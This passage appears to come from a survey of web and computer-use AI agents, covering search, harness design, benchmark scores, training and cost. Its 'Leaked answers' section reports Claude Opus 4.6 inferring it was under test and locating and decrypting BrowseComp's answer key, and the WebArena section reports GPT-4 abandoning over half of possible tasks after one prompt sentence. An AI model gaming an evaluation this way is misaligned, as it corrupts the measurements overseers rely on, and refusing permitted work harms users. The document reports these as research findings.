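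Yu and colleagues attribute the gain to keeping chains of reasoning intact, but this may be only part of the explanation. The score rose by 4.6 points on Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple factual questions, and by 3.5 points on HotpotQA, where every question needs two passages. If conclusions helped mainly by carrying facts from page to page, the gain should have been larger on HotpotQA. They may also stop the agent from repeating searches, which would help with simple questions too.

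### Stopping too early

A model with a good memory still has to judge whether it has read enough. Wu and colleagues found that smaller models in the ReAct loop often answered after a few clicks, whether or not they had found anything relevant. In other cases, the agent opened the right page but still gave the wrong answer.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights to imitate the successful searches of one with 32 billion. The small model searched less than its teacher, even though it could recall fewer facts. It made 1.89 searches per HotpotQA question and scored 47.9, while the teacher made 3.02 and scored 60.3. (The score measures how much the answer's words overlap with the answer key.) The small model seems to have searched too little because the teacher sometimes skipped a search when it could recall the fact, and the small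 model learned to do the same even when it could not.

The researchers then kept only the trajectories in which the teacher had looked everything up. After training on these, the small model made 2.47 searches per question and its score rose to 57.6. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the relevant documents are much harder to find, the same change made no difference (10.1 before and 10.0 after). So searching too little was the main problem on the easier questions, but a model also has to choose the right searches.

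In another test, Liu and colleagues gave the small model the passages that the large one had found, and its accuracy rose from 47.9% to 74.7%. They conclude that the bottleneck is finding information rather than reasoning about it. However, they used only questions that the large model had answered correctly, which are presumably easier than average, so the rise overstates the effect.

### Simpler pages and fewer commands

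Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AgentOccam*, improved an agent mostly by removing things, whereas the experiments described so far added to it. They started with a plain GPT-4 Turbo agent, which completed 16.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a shop's administration pages, a forum, a map and the programming site GitLab. They changed only the text that the model received and the commands that it could use, with no exemplars or further training, and the agent then completed 43.1%.

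They made the changes in five stages:

1. They removed commands that the model rarely used well, such as hovering over an element or switching tabs, and added `note`, which saves a fact, and `stop`, which ends the task with an answer.
2. They removed scrolling and gave the model the whole page at once. The agent had tended to scroll up and down when it did not know what to do.
3. They shortened each page by merging elements that repeated the same label and rewriting tables in a compact format.
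4. They added parts of earlier pages to the context. When the model gives a command, it also names the important elements on the page, and the harness keeps those elements and their immediate surroundings.
5. They added `branch`, which starts a new sub-plan, and `prune`, which abandons one. Once the model starts a new sub-plan, the harness leaves out the pages that belonged to earlier ones.

Adding a memory in the fourth stage reduced repetition. The average number of steps per task fell from 12.0 to 8.6, and the number of clicks over the whole benchmark fell from 6,890 to 4,625. The agent gave the `stop` command in 571 of the 812 tasks before this change and in 801 after it. In most of the 241 tasks where it originally didn't give the command, it had presumably wandered until it reached the step limit. The memory made each observation slightly longer, but with fewer steps, the agent read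 about a quarter fewer tokens per task.

The same change lowered the success rate by 3.2 points on the shop and by 6.0 points on the forum. Yang and colleagues say that it hurts when pages are dense or when a task involves moving between many pages. One would hope for a memory to help, especially in the second case. On the 48 tasks that involved more than one site, the finished agent succeeded on seven and the plain agent on eight. AgentOccam's large overall gain therefore came from tasks within one site, and it is weak evidence that pruned pages help a model combine information from different sites.

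It is also hard to tell how much the planning commands contributed. Success rose on nearly every site when the researchers added them, but the agent used `branch` only 34 times and `prune` only 47 times in the whole benchmark. Use of the ordinary "back" command more than tripled after the change, from 94 to 339, so the new instructions may have made the agent more likely to leave a dead end.

### Trying several links before choosing one

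An agent that follows a bad link has to detect the mistake and recover from it. Yang and colleagues found that at some important steps the model had a fair chance of producing the right command but often produced a different one. When the model instead listed several commands and a second GPT-4 Turbo call chose among them, the success rate rose from 43.1% to 45.7%. But the second call still had no information about where each command would lead.

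Koh and colleagues let the agent find out. Their method, best-first tree search, repeats four steps:

1. The harness takes the most promising page from a list of pages waiting for attention, and brings the browser to it.
2. An evaluator, GPT-4o with a separate prompt, judges whether the task is done, is on the way to success or has failed. These count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the harness averages 20 such judgements.
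3. The agent's model produces 20 suggestions for the next command, and the harness carries out the five most common ones.
4. The five resulting pages join the list, ranked for now by the score of the page they came from.

The search ends when a page scores high enough or the harness has examined 20 pages. The agent then goes to the best page found. In the library example, the agent would open "People", "Edith Marlow" and "Thomas Reed" in turn, and the evaluator should give the staff list a low score.

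With GPT-4o, search raised the success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a related set of 910 tasks involving images. On a sample of 200 of the visual tasks, success was 24.5% without search, 32.0% when the search examined five pages at a time and 37.0% when it examined 20. An evaluator that was always right about whether the task was complete would have raised success to 43.5%. Running the whole task several times and keeping the attempt the evaluator scored highest reached only about 30%, so much of the benefit came from abandoning bad paths early.

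The evaluator receives screenshots of all the pages on the current path, while the agent receives only the current page, so some of the improvement might come from the evaluator's access to earlier pages. That probably does not explain all of it, because a weaker evaluator that received only the latest screenshot still raised success to 30.0%. Search helps with dead ends, but it does not put 1884 into the agent's context when the agent reaches Thomas Reed's page. The agent still needs notes or a history to combine what it finds.

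### Why search is hard on a live site

To return to an earlier page, Koh and colleagues reset the simulated website and repeat the commands that led there. They don't rely on the browser's "back" button because it can lose the scroll position and any text typed into a form. Resetting works well in a simulator, where it erases everything the agent has done.

A live shop cannot be reset this way. If the agent places an order on the way to a page, restarting the browser does not cancel it, and repeating the commands would place another. Even the first order may be unwanted, because the agent tries commands during the search to find out what they do. With five suggestions at each page, it might press "Buy now" only because that was the fifth most common suggestion.

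Koh and colleagues suggest blocking such commands with site-specific rules or a classifier that predicts which ones cannot be undone. Another option is to train a model to predict what a command would do, so that the agent can search among predictions. They point out that search is easier in programming, where software can restore the files. Search should also be fairly safe when the agent only reads, as in the library example, because following a link to a biography rarely changes anything. But it is still slow because it takes up to 20 times as many model calls.

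### Facts that are hard to find and easy to check

OpenAI's BrowseComp tests long searches on the open web. LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 128k* describes the benchmark's 1,266 questions as requiring persistent and creative search, with short answers that are easy to verify. Suppose the library question were reversed, and the agent had to find a library designed by a woman born in 1884 and opened by a mayor seven years younger. Checking that Ashby Road fits would take only three pages, but finding it could mean reading about hundreds of libraries. No link leads from the question to the answer, so the agent has to decide which clue to search for first and keep track of the candidates it has ruled out.

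Scores on BrowseComp have risen quickly. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* lists 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent built for long web searches, and 68.9% for the later ChatGPT agent, both from 2025. In August 2026, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compared four leading models, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored highest at 91.2%. The benchmark site Steel.dev lists 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, and LLM Reference lists 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

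These three figures come from the companies that made the models, and Agarwal and Jain found no independent verification of such scores. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, has since provided at least a partial check by running Claude Opus 5 with four search providers and different limits on the number of searches. The best result was 89.0%, with a 95% confidence range of 86.2% to 91.3%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure.

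According to the reports, Opus 5 could use up to ten million tokens, and its harness condensed the history whenever it reached 200,000. Kimi K3, with a window of a million tokens, scored 90.4% without this kind of memory management and 91.2% with it. The choice of memory method therefore seems to matter much less for a recent model with a large window than it did for the agents of 2024, at least on questions like these.

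BrowseComp leaves a good deal unmeasured. Since each question has one short answer, the test does not show whether an agent can write a balanced account of a disputed subject or find every item that belongs on a list. It also doesn't require the agent to buy, book or change anything. It checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess scores the same as a careful search. Outside the test, users have to judge when to trust an answer without an answer key.

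### Leaked answers

An agent that searches the open web can also find answers to the test it is taking. *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that BrowseComp answers leak through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, and then appear in search results. A model that copies such an answer is marked correct without solving the problem.

Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp results for answers taken from benchmark materials. When several copies of the model worked together, 11 of the 1,266 answers came from such materials, according to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of the findings. Nine were ordinary leaks. In the other two, the model inferred that it was probably taking a test, identified BrowseComp, found the answer key and decrypted it. *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted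 answer keys* reports that one of these two runs used 40.5 million tokens. It also reports that the rate of answers from benchmark materials was 0.87% for the group of agents and 0.24% for a single agent, and attributes the difference to the group's longer searches, which gave it more chances to find leaked material.

Leaks on this scale could add at most 0.87 points to the score, so they explain almost none of the rise from about 50% to about 90%. But they could easily change the order of the leading models, which are less than a point apart. Leaked answers can also get into a model's training data, and checking what the agent read during the test would not detect that.

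## How well do these agents perform, and how much is due to training?

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) reported in *WebArena* that a prompted GPT-4 completed 14.4% of a set of everyday web tasks, while people completed 78.2%. Three years later, several models complete about 70% of the tasks in a corrected edition. But the best agent completed only 20.6% of the much longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, published in June 2026. The models, harnesses, tasks and judges all changed between these results, so the figures alone do not show how much training contributed. A few experiments that changed mainly one of these at a time give a better idea.

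### WebArena's first agents

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a version of Google's PaLM 2 on WebArena's 812 tasks. Their prompt described the browser and its commands and gave two worked examples. At each turn the model received the task, the page's accessibility tree and its own previous command, so it had about as much history as natbot.

A program checked each result. If the task was to post on a forum, the program found the newest post and checked its text and location. If the task was a question, it looked for an exact match or a required string, or used GPT-4 to check whether the answer meant the same as the reference answer.

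Some tasks were impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop did not publish, and the correct response was to say so. One version of the prompt told the model to stop if it believed a task was impossible. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of models that wrote out their reasoning before each command.

| Model | Told to stop if impossible | Possible tasks | Impossible tasks | All tasks |
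|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | Yes | 4.0 | 27.8 | 5.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 6.4 | 58.3 | 8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 6.1 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 8.6 | 77.8 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4 | No | 13.0 | 44.4 | 14.4 |

Judging by the percentages, 36 of the 812 tasks were impossible. An agent that declared every task impossible would have scored 4.4%, nearly as much as PaLM 2. With the one-sentence instruction, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Removing the instruction raised GPT-4's overall score but lowered GPT-3.5's, widening the gap between them from 3 points to 8.

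The human score comes from five computer science students, who did 170 of the tasks. Half of their failures came from misreading the task, giving an incomplete answer, or not finishing the task.

The checks could be wrong too. A check that looks for the right name accepts an answer that lists it among five customers, and an exact-match check can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. WebArena-Verified is a later edition of the 812 tasks with corrected answers and evaluators, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores on the original. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which presents a family of models trained to operate computers, gives scores on this edition of 71.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

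### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Two newer benchmarks test agents on live websites. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks. *BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used it with WebJudge-7B, a model that decides whether an agent has succeeded. WebRetriever has 1,550 tasks on 800 websites, and its hardest format requires an agent to find one exact answer by operating the site's own pages. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a competition based on that format.

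OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks on a desktop computer. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts in an email account, charges on a bank's website and personal details from an earlier claim. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

| Source and date | Task set | Model and harness | Judge | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2023 | WebArena, 812 tasks | GPT-4, two worked examples | Programs, with GPT-4 for some answers | 14.4 |
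| *NorthCUA Technical Report*, autumn 2026 | WebArena-Verified, 812 tasks | GPT-6 Astra, run by NorthCUA's developers | Corrected evaluators | 71.6 |
| *NorthCUA Technical Report*, autumn 2026 | WebArena-Verified, 812 tasks | NorthCUA-Pro, its developers' harness | Corrected evaluators | 73.9 |
| Tang and colleagues, August 2026 | Online-Mind2Web, 300 tasks | BrowserForge-9B, screenshots only | WebJudge-7B | 38.0 |
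| Tang and colleagues, August 2026 | Online-Mind2Web, 300 tasks | Navigator, a proprietary agent | WebJudge-7B | 78.7 |
| Han, September 2026 | WebRetriever leaderboard | Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's computer-use harness | People verified the results | 47 |
| Han, September 2026 | WebRetriever competition, 100 hidden tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, WebFovea | Reference answers and a manual review | 57.0 |
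| *OSWorld 2.0*, June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, 108 tasks | Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's computer-use tool | Mostly programs | 20.6 |
| *NorthCUA Technical Report*, autumn 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, 108 tasks | Claude Fable 5.1, as Anthropic reported | Mostly programs | 41.7 |

Scores on different task sets are not comparable, so the table does not rank the agents. Even the two WebRetriever rows use different tasks and checks. On OSWorld 2.0, the best reported completion rate doubled in a few months, although Anthropic may have used different limits in its own run.

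### Why the figures conflict

OSWorld 2.0 divides each task into checkpoints, 27 on average. An agent must satisfy all of them to complete a task, but it earns partial credit for those it satisfies. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the credit. If it earned full credit on the completed tasks, it earned about 43% on average on the rest.

Models can rank differently on partial credit and on tasks completed. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but finished fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). Someone who needs an expense claim submitted will care about completion, while partial credit helps a developer detect small improvements.

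*CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 76.9% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. The score includes partial credit and covers 52 selected tasks, so it can't be compared with the completion rates in the table.

Automatic judges also make mistakes. According to Han, WebRetriever's navigation judge agrees with human experts 91.2% of the time. If every disagreement went the same way, a score could be wrong by almost nine points. Tang and colleagues add that the Online-Mind2Web study found several agents to be weaker than earlier numbers suggested.

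The researchers' own results raise a further doubt. WebJudge-7B counted 33.3% of the smaller BrowserForge model's attempts as successes. But when the researchers sorted 100 of its attempts by how they ended, they classed only 11 as completed and the other 89 as failures, mostly because the agent kept clicking the same spot, scrolling or going back. A random sample would almost never differ this much by chance. The sorting rule may have misclassified some successful attempts, or WebJudge-7B may have counted too many attempts as successes.

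Scores on live websites also depend on whether the sites are reachable and the reference answers are current. When Han ran WebRetriever's 100 public tasks, 13 of the reference answers no longer matched the site or used a different definition, and 16 sites were unreachable from his network, so even a perfect agent would have scored only about 70. An outdated answer key can also give credit to an agent that recalls last year's figure and none to one that reads the current page. WebArena and OSWorld 2.0 avoid these problems by running their own copies of websites.

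Small differences on any of these benchmarks mean very little. NorthCUA-Pro's lead of 2.3 points over GPT-6 Astra is about one standard error, assuming the two results are independent. Its developers also took many of the scores they compared it with from other companies, which had used different settings. On OSWorld 2.0, one task is worth almost a point.

### The same model in different harnesses

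Han used Claude Opus 4.6 for all four of his entries in the WebRetriever competition and changed only the harness. His score rose from 31.0 to 57.0 between 29 August and 2 September.

The organisers had given every team a starting harness written for a different model. It took screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels, but the service that ran Claude shrank them to about 1440 by 810 before the model received them. The harness treated Claude's coordinates as positions on the full-sized screen. When Claude aimed at a box labelled "Movie" on a film site, it gave coordinates of about (284, 396), which were correct for the smaller image. On the full-sized screen the box was at (379, 528), so the click missed. Multiplying both coordinates by 4/3 fixed the clicks. A version with this correction and some other changes completed 20 of 24 development tasks, up from 8.

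Such faults look like bad reasoning. According to the prompt, a line break after typed text would press Enter, but the harness never pressed it, and 22% of the model's typing commands relied on this. The model also sometimes invented the rest of an episode, including the website's responses, as described in the first section. In one case the harness submitted an invented answer at the first step.

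Some of the 26-point rise came from finishing more tasks rather than from better answers. The first entry ran out of time after 79 of the 100 tasks, and Han estimates that the extra tasks finished by the second account for about seven of the ten points it gained. Each entry was also run only once, on websites that change, but the total rise is too large to be just luck. It mostly shows how much a faulty harness can lower a model's score.

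A harness can also raise a score in unintended ways. Han's early version had a command that could open any web address, and 58% of its correct answers came from shortcuts such as using a search engine or requesting data directly from a site's database service. He removed the command because the competition forbade such shortcuts.

Similarly, AgentOccam's simpler pages and commands more than doubled GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on the original WebArena. Han compares his work to SWE-agent, a 2024 programming agent whose developers found that its interface design strongly affected how well a model solved software problems.

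But a more elaborate harness does not always improve performance. Aggarwal and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna both through a direct connection and through the Codex harness. They ran it on 50 tasks from OSWorld, the older benchmark of short desktop tasks, at three levels of reasoning effort. Scores are percentages and include partial credit.

| Reasoning | Direct connection | Time per task | Codex | Time per task |
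|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 61.8 | 74 s | 75.6 | 145 s |
| Medium | 75.6 | 119 s | 67.6 | 189 s |
| High | 81.6 | 161 s | 79.6 | 325 s |

Codex helped a lot at the low setting, but at the other two it was slower and less accurate. Its score fell from low to medium and then rose again, which suggests that chance accounts for several points. Aggarwal and colleagues note that such evaluations are generally noisy, citing the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that provides shared infrastructure for testing agents.

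### The same model before and after training

Tang and colleagues tested two small Qwen3.5 models before and after training them on recorded attempts at web tasks. They collected 203,238 of these attempts, each on a different website, running up to 300 browsers at a time. For each site, a large model proposed three tasks and picked the most feasible, which an agent built on browser-use then tried to do.

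The researchers discarded attempts that had not ended properly and used a large model to filter out those that seemed to have failed. About 30% of the recorded steps remained. They took 200,000 of these and used another model to rewrite the reasoning in a consistent style. The small models then learned to produce that reasoning and the next command from a screenshot.

On Online-Mind2Web, the success rate rose from 25.7% to 33.3% for the model with four billion weights, and from 29.3% to 38.0% for the model with nine billion. The smaller model completed 23 more of the 300 tasks.

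Most of the benefit depended on removing failed attempts. The smaller model scored 24.0% after training on the raw recordings, slightly worse than with no extra training. Applying both filters raised the score to 31.0%, and rewriting the reasoning added the last two points. Training on half of the final set gave only 27.3%, so the amount of data also mattered.

These figures measure how much imitation improved models that already had a good deal of other training. Some of the gain comes from the larger models that proposed the tasks, judged the attempts and rewrote the reasoning. The results fit those of ReAct, where writing thoughts helped small PaLM models only after they had been trained on successful trajectories.

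The *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes three larger training programmes stage by stage. The developers started with Qwen3.5 models of 9, 35 and 397 billion weights, which became NorthCUA-Nano, Mini and Pro. They first trained the models broadly on operating interfaces, using over four million recorded steps, and then on long, complete attempts whose results a program had checked. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the models made fresh attempts at about 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks, and training made the actions that had worked more likely. The table shows percentages after each stage.

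| Model and stage | WebArena-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, tasks finished | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, broad training | 54.9 | 0.9 | 24.2 |
| Nano, checked attempts | 64.2 | 12.0 | 40.9 |
| Nano, reinforcement learning | 67.2 | 13.0 | 45.6 |
| Mini, broad training | 65.4 | 2.8 | 25.6 |
| Mini, checked attempts | 68.0 | 18.5 | 46.3 |
| Mini, reinforcement learning | 70.4 | 18.5 | 50.1 |
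| Pro, broad training | 69.1 | 9.3 | 30.6 |
| Pro, checked attempts | 69.6 | 27.3 | 63.6 |
| Pro, reinforcement learning | 73.9 | 30.6 | 66.8 |

Training on checked attempts made the most difference on long tasks. It tripled the number of OSWorld 2.0 tasks that Pro finished but hardly changed Pro's score on WebArena-Verified. Reinforcement learning had a smaller effect, and for Mini it raised partial credit but not the number of finished tasks.

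Nano scored less than five points below GPT-6 Astra on WebArena-Verified. On OSWorld 2.0, it finished 13.0% of the tasks, while Claude Fable 5.1 finished 41.7%. Specialised training therefore seems to offset much of a small model's disadvantage on short web tasks, but much less of it on long ones.

The table does not include the models' scores from before the broad training. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the older desktop benchmark, Qwen's developers report 41.8% for the nine-billion-weight model that became Nano, and Nano's final score was 78.9%. That would be a 37-point gain, but the two scores come from different teams, and some of the difference could be due to the harness.

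### Newer models in the same harness

Other comparisons keep the harness fixed and change the model. In a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues, PaLM 2 completed 5.1% of tasks, GPT-3.5 8.8% and GPT-4 11.7%, all with the same prompt. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 finished 13.9% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 finished 18.5% when both gave one command at a time. Their partial-credit scores were almost identical, at 49.1% and 49.3%.

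Aggarwal and colleagues found a much larger difference between two generations of Google's Gemini Flash on their 50 OSWorld tasks. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 59.6% at its best setting, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% with little reasoning. Both models ran on the same tasks and virtual machines, using publicly available interfaces rather than a harness built for the test.

We can't attribute those 32 points to general ability, because Google may also have trained the newer model on many more computer tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues observe that developers have increasingly prioritized computer use in new releases. Swapping one commercial model for another therefore measures the combined effect of general ability and agent training. We can separate the effects of NorthCUA's training stages only because its developers published the intermediate scores.

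### What "prompting alone" presupposes

As defined in the first section, a prompted agent uses a model that has not been trained to act in such loops. But the model may have been trained to follow instructions, which matters almost as much. A model trained only to continue text may respond to an instruction by writing more instructions, because many documents continue that way. Training it to follow instructions makes it far more likely to do what the prompt describes.

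Text-davinci-002, one of the GPT-3 versions available in 2022, was trained to follow instructions. Yao and colleagues used it to repeat their ReAct tests, and Friedman's published code for natbot calls it. Natbot therefore did not rely on prompting alone, although its three examples might have been enough for a model trained only to continue text. Goodside's first Python prompt was an instruction with no examples, so it probably depended more on instruction training. The ReAct runs with PaLM come closest to prompting alone, because their prompts gave the model complete worked trajectories to imitate.

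In WebArena, a single sentence in the prompt about impossible tasks led GPT-4 to abandon more than half of the tasks that were possible. Training for conversation can also lower performance, as it did for some chat models in the household game.

It is hard to find a leading model today that acts as an agent through prompting alone. The Claude models in *OSWorld 2.0*, for example, use Anthropic's computer-use tool, and Anthropic trains Claude on its own command formats. NorthCUA's developers describe their training in detail, but other companies publish much less about theirs.

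GPT-4 in WebArena may be one of the last well-documented cases of a leading model with little or no agent training, although OpenAI has not published enough to confirm this. If so, prompting alone enabled a strong 2023 model to complete about 14% of realistic web tasks. AgentOccam's results suggest that it could have completed considerably more with a better harness. To measure what prompting alone could achieve now, researchers would need a version of a current model from before its agent training, which the leading companies generally do not offer.

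### Cost and speed

An agent that completes more tasks may also cost much more to run. The first two columns of figures in this table come from *OSWorld 2.0*. The last column divides the cost by the completion rate, so it includes the money spent on failed attempts.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Tasks finished (%) | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 20.6 | about $350 |
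| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | 18.2 | about $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0 | about $195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $22.30 | 8.3 | about $270 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6 | about $50 |

Opus 4.8 finished only two or three more tasks than Opus 4.7, and each finished task cost nearly twice as much. MiniMax M3 succeeded in only about one of every 22 attempts, and its user would have to work out which one, so it is less of a bargain than it looks.

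Every model in the table except Sonnet and MiniMax M3 could give several commands before receiving another screenshot. This cut Opus 4.8's average number of steps from 191 to 103, but its cost only from $76.10 to $72.40. The time saved can be proportionally larger: when Aggarwal and colleagues restricted GPT-6 Astra to one command at a time on the older OSWorld tasks, its score stayed at 91.6% but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

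Two models with the same score can also differ greatly in price. On those tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched GPT-6 Astra's score in almost the same time, but cost $0.11 per task compared with Astra's $0.71.

Reducing the reasoning or the delay at each step can make the whole task take longer. With little reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash Preview kept repeating commands that had failed, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. With medium reasoning, it wrote more than twice as many tokens but needed 33 steps instead of 56, and the average time fell from 492 to 268 seconds. In another test, Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay before each screenshot to a few milliseconds. GPT-6 Astra then took 99.0 seconds per task instead of 89.5, because some screenshots were taken before the program had reacted and the agent had to ask for another.

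Han paid $170 to $230 for a run of 100 web tasks, or about $2 per task. At each step, his agent processed about 10,600 input tokens and generated 127 output tokens. Nearly all of the input was the five latest screenshots, which the harness resent at every step.

NorthCUA's developers tried to save time on the output instead. For simple commands such as clicks, a small added component scores the controls on the page and picks one, so the model doesn't have to write the command token by token. The model still writes out anything that needs text. On WebArena-Verified, this reduced Nano's average time from 617 to 267 seconds per task, while its success rate fell from 64.2% to 60.6%. The times cover only tasks that every version completed, so they leave out failures, which tend to take more steps. NorthCUA-Pro, for example, failed 26.1% of the WebArena-Verified tasks but spent 38.4% of its decisions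 on them.

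## Why do longer tasks fail more often?

NorthCUA-Pro completed 73.9% of the short web tasks in WebArena-Verified but only 30.6% of the long desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0. The simplest explanation, which is only partly right, is that a longer task has more steps and therefore more chances to fail. This explanation gives researchers a formula to test, but it leaves out that tasks also differ in difficulty and that one fault can cause many failures.

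### A small risk at every step

Suppose that a task has n steps, that every step has to succeed, and that each one succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The task then succeeds with probability

S(n) = pⁿ.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of 100-step tasks. If it gets 95% right, it completes about 36% of 20-step tasks.

If a task requires every step to succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, an agent will complete half of the tasks that are n = ln 0.5 / ln p steps long. That is about 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 steps when p is 99.9%. The second agent can handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, even though the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

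Agents can also repair mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, a step fails for good with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and

S(n) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ.

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, repairs cut the failure rate per step from 5% to 1% and raise the success rate over 20 steps from about 36% to 82%. The formula leaves out the extra steps a real agent needs to make those repairs. When Han doubled the step limit from 40 to 80 on eight web tasks, his agent solved four of them, up from at most one.

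The value of r also depends on the environment. In the library session, Python's error message let the model fix its code, but nothing alerted it to the misleading average. Some errors, such as placing an unwanted order, may be impossible to repair.

### From steps to minutes

Two agents can take very different numbers of steps on the same task, so the research non-profit METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

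Each model typically attempts each task eight times. As METR (2026) explains in a March note on its modelling assumptions, it then fits a curve for each model, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t = h, so h is its 50% time horizon. Its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A horizon of four hours refers to tasks that take a person four hours, and the agent is usually much faster.

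*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. The agent's chance of success is then pⁿ, where n is the number of minutes instead of steps and p is the chance of getting through one minute without failing. Each agent therefore has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work only a quarter of the time, because it would have to succeed on both days.

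Ord found that this curve, which assumes a constant failure rate, fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, using one parameter per agent instead of two. An agent that promptly repairs four-fifths of its errors also has a constant failure rate, only a lower one, so the fit doesn't quite support Ord's inference that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

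If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, they were about 1 hour 10 minutes and 11 hours 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.10.

People fit the constant-rate prediction even less well. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the predicted success rate at 12 hours as 6.25%, but his own squaring rule gives 0.4%, so the mismatch is larger than he suggests.

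### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) replied to Ord with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 but falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, so that an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and people at about 0.37. With κ at 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 0.15 times the 50% horizon. Ord accepted this analysis and dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

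He may have conceded too much. Suppose that half the tasks in a suite have a half-life of 30 minutes for some agent, the other half have a half-life of 50 hours, and the failure rate stays constant during each task. Over the whole suite, the agent reaches 80% success at about 22 minutes and 50% at about 2 hours 27 minutes, again a ratio of 0.15. On tasks several hours long, the agent almost never completes the hard kind. Its remaining successes are on the easy kind, where success declines slowly, so the combined curve flattens out.

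Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of constant failure rates can produce any curve of METR's form whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Tasks in which the risk of failure rises over time can produce the same curve. The low ratio between these horizons for Opus 4.6 therefore does not show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works.

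The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is low partly because of how METR fits its curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. Errors in the human completion times have a similar effect on the results for the most capable models. METR estimates that one person's time on a task is within a factor of about three of the task's true length in 80% of cases. The table shows how the figures for Opus 4.6 change under some of the alternatives METR tried.

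| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h | over 2 h | over 0.2 |
| Standard curve, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
| Same slope for all models, also adjusted | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.19 |

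METR considers the adjustments very uncertain, but they all move the ratio towards 0.32 without reaching it. Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length could explain the remaining gap.

### Running the same task again

An agent with a 50% success rate might have a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, or it might always succeed at half of the tasks and always fail at the rest. If we pick a task at random and run it four times, the first agent has a 6% chance of succeeding all four times, and the second has a 50% chance. Researchers call this probability pass^4, and it matters to anyone who wants an agent to do the same job every week.

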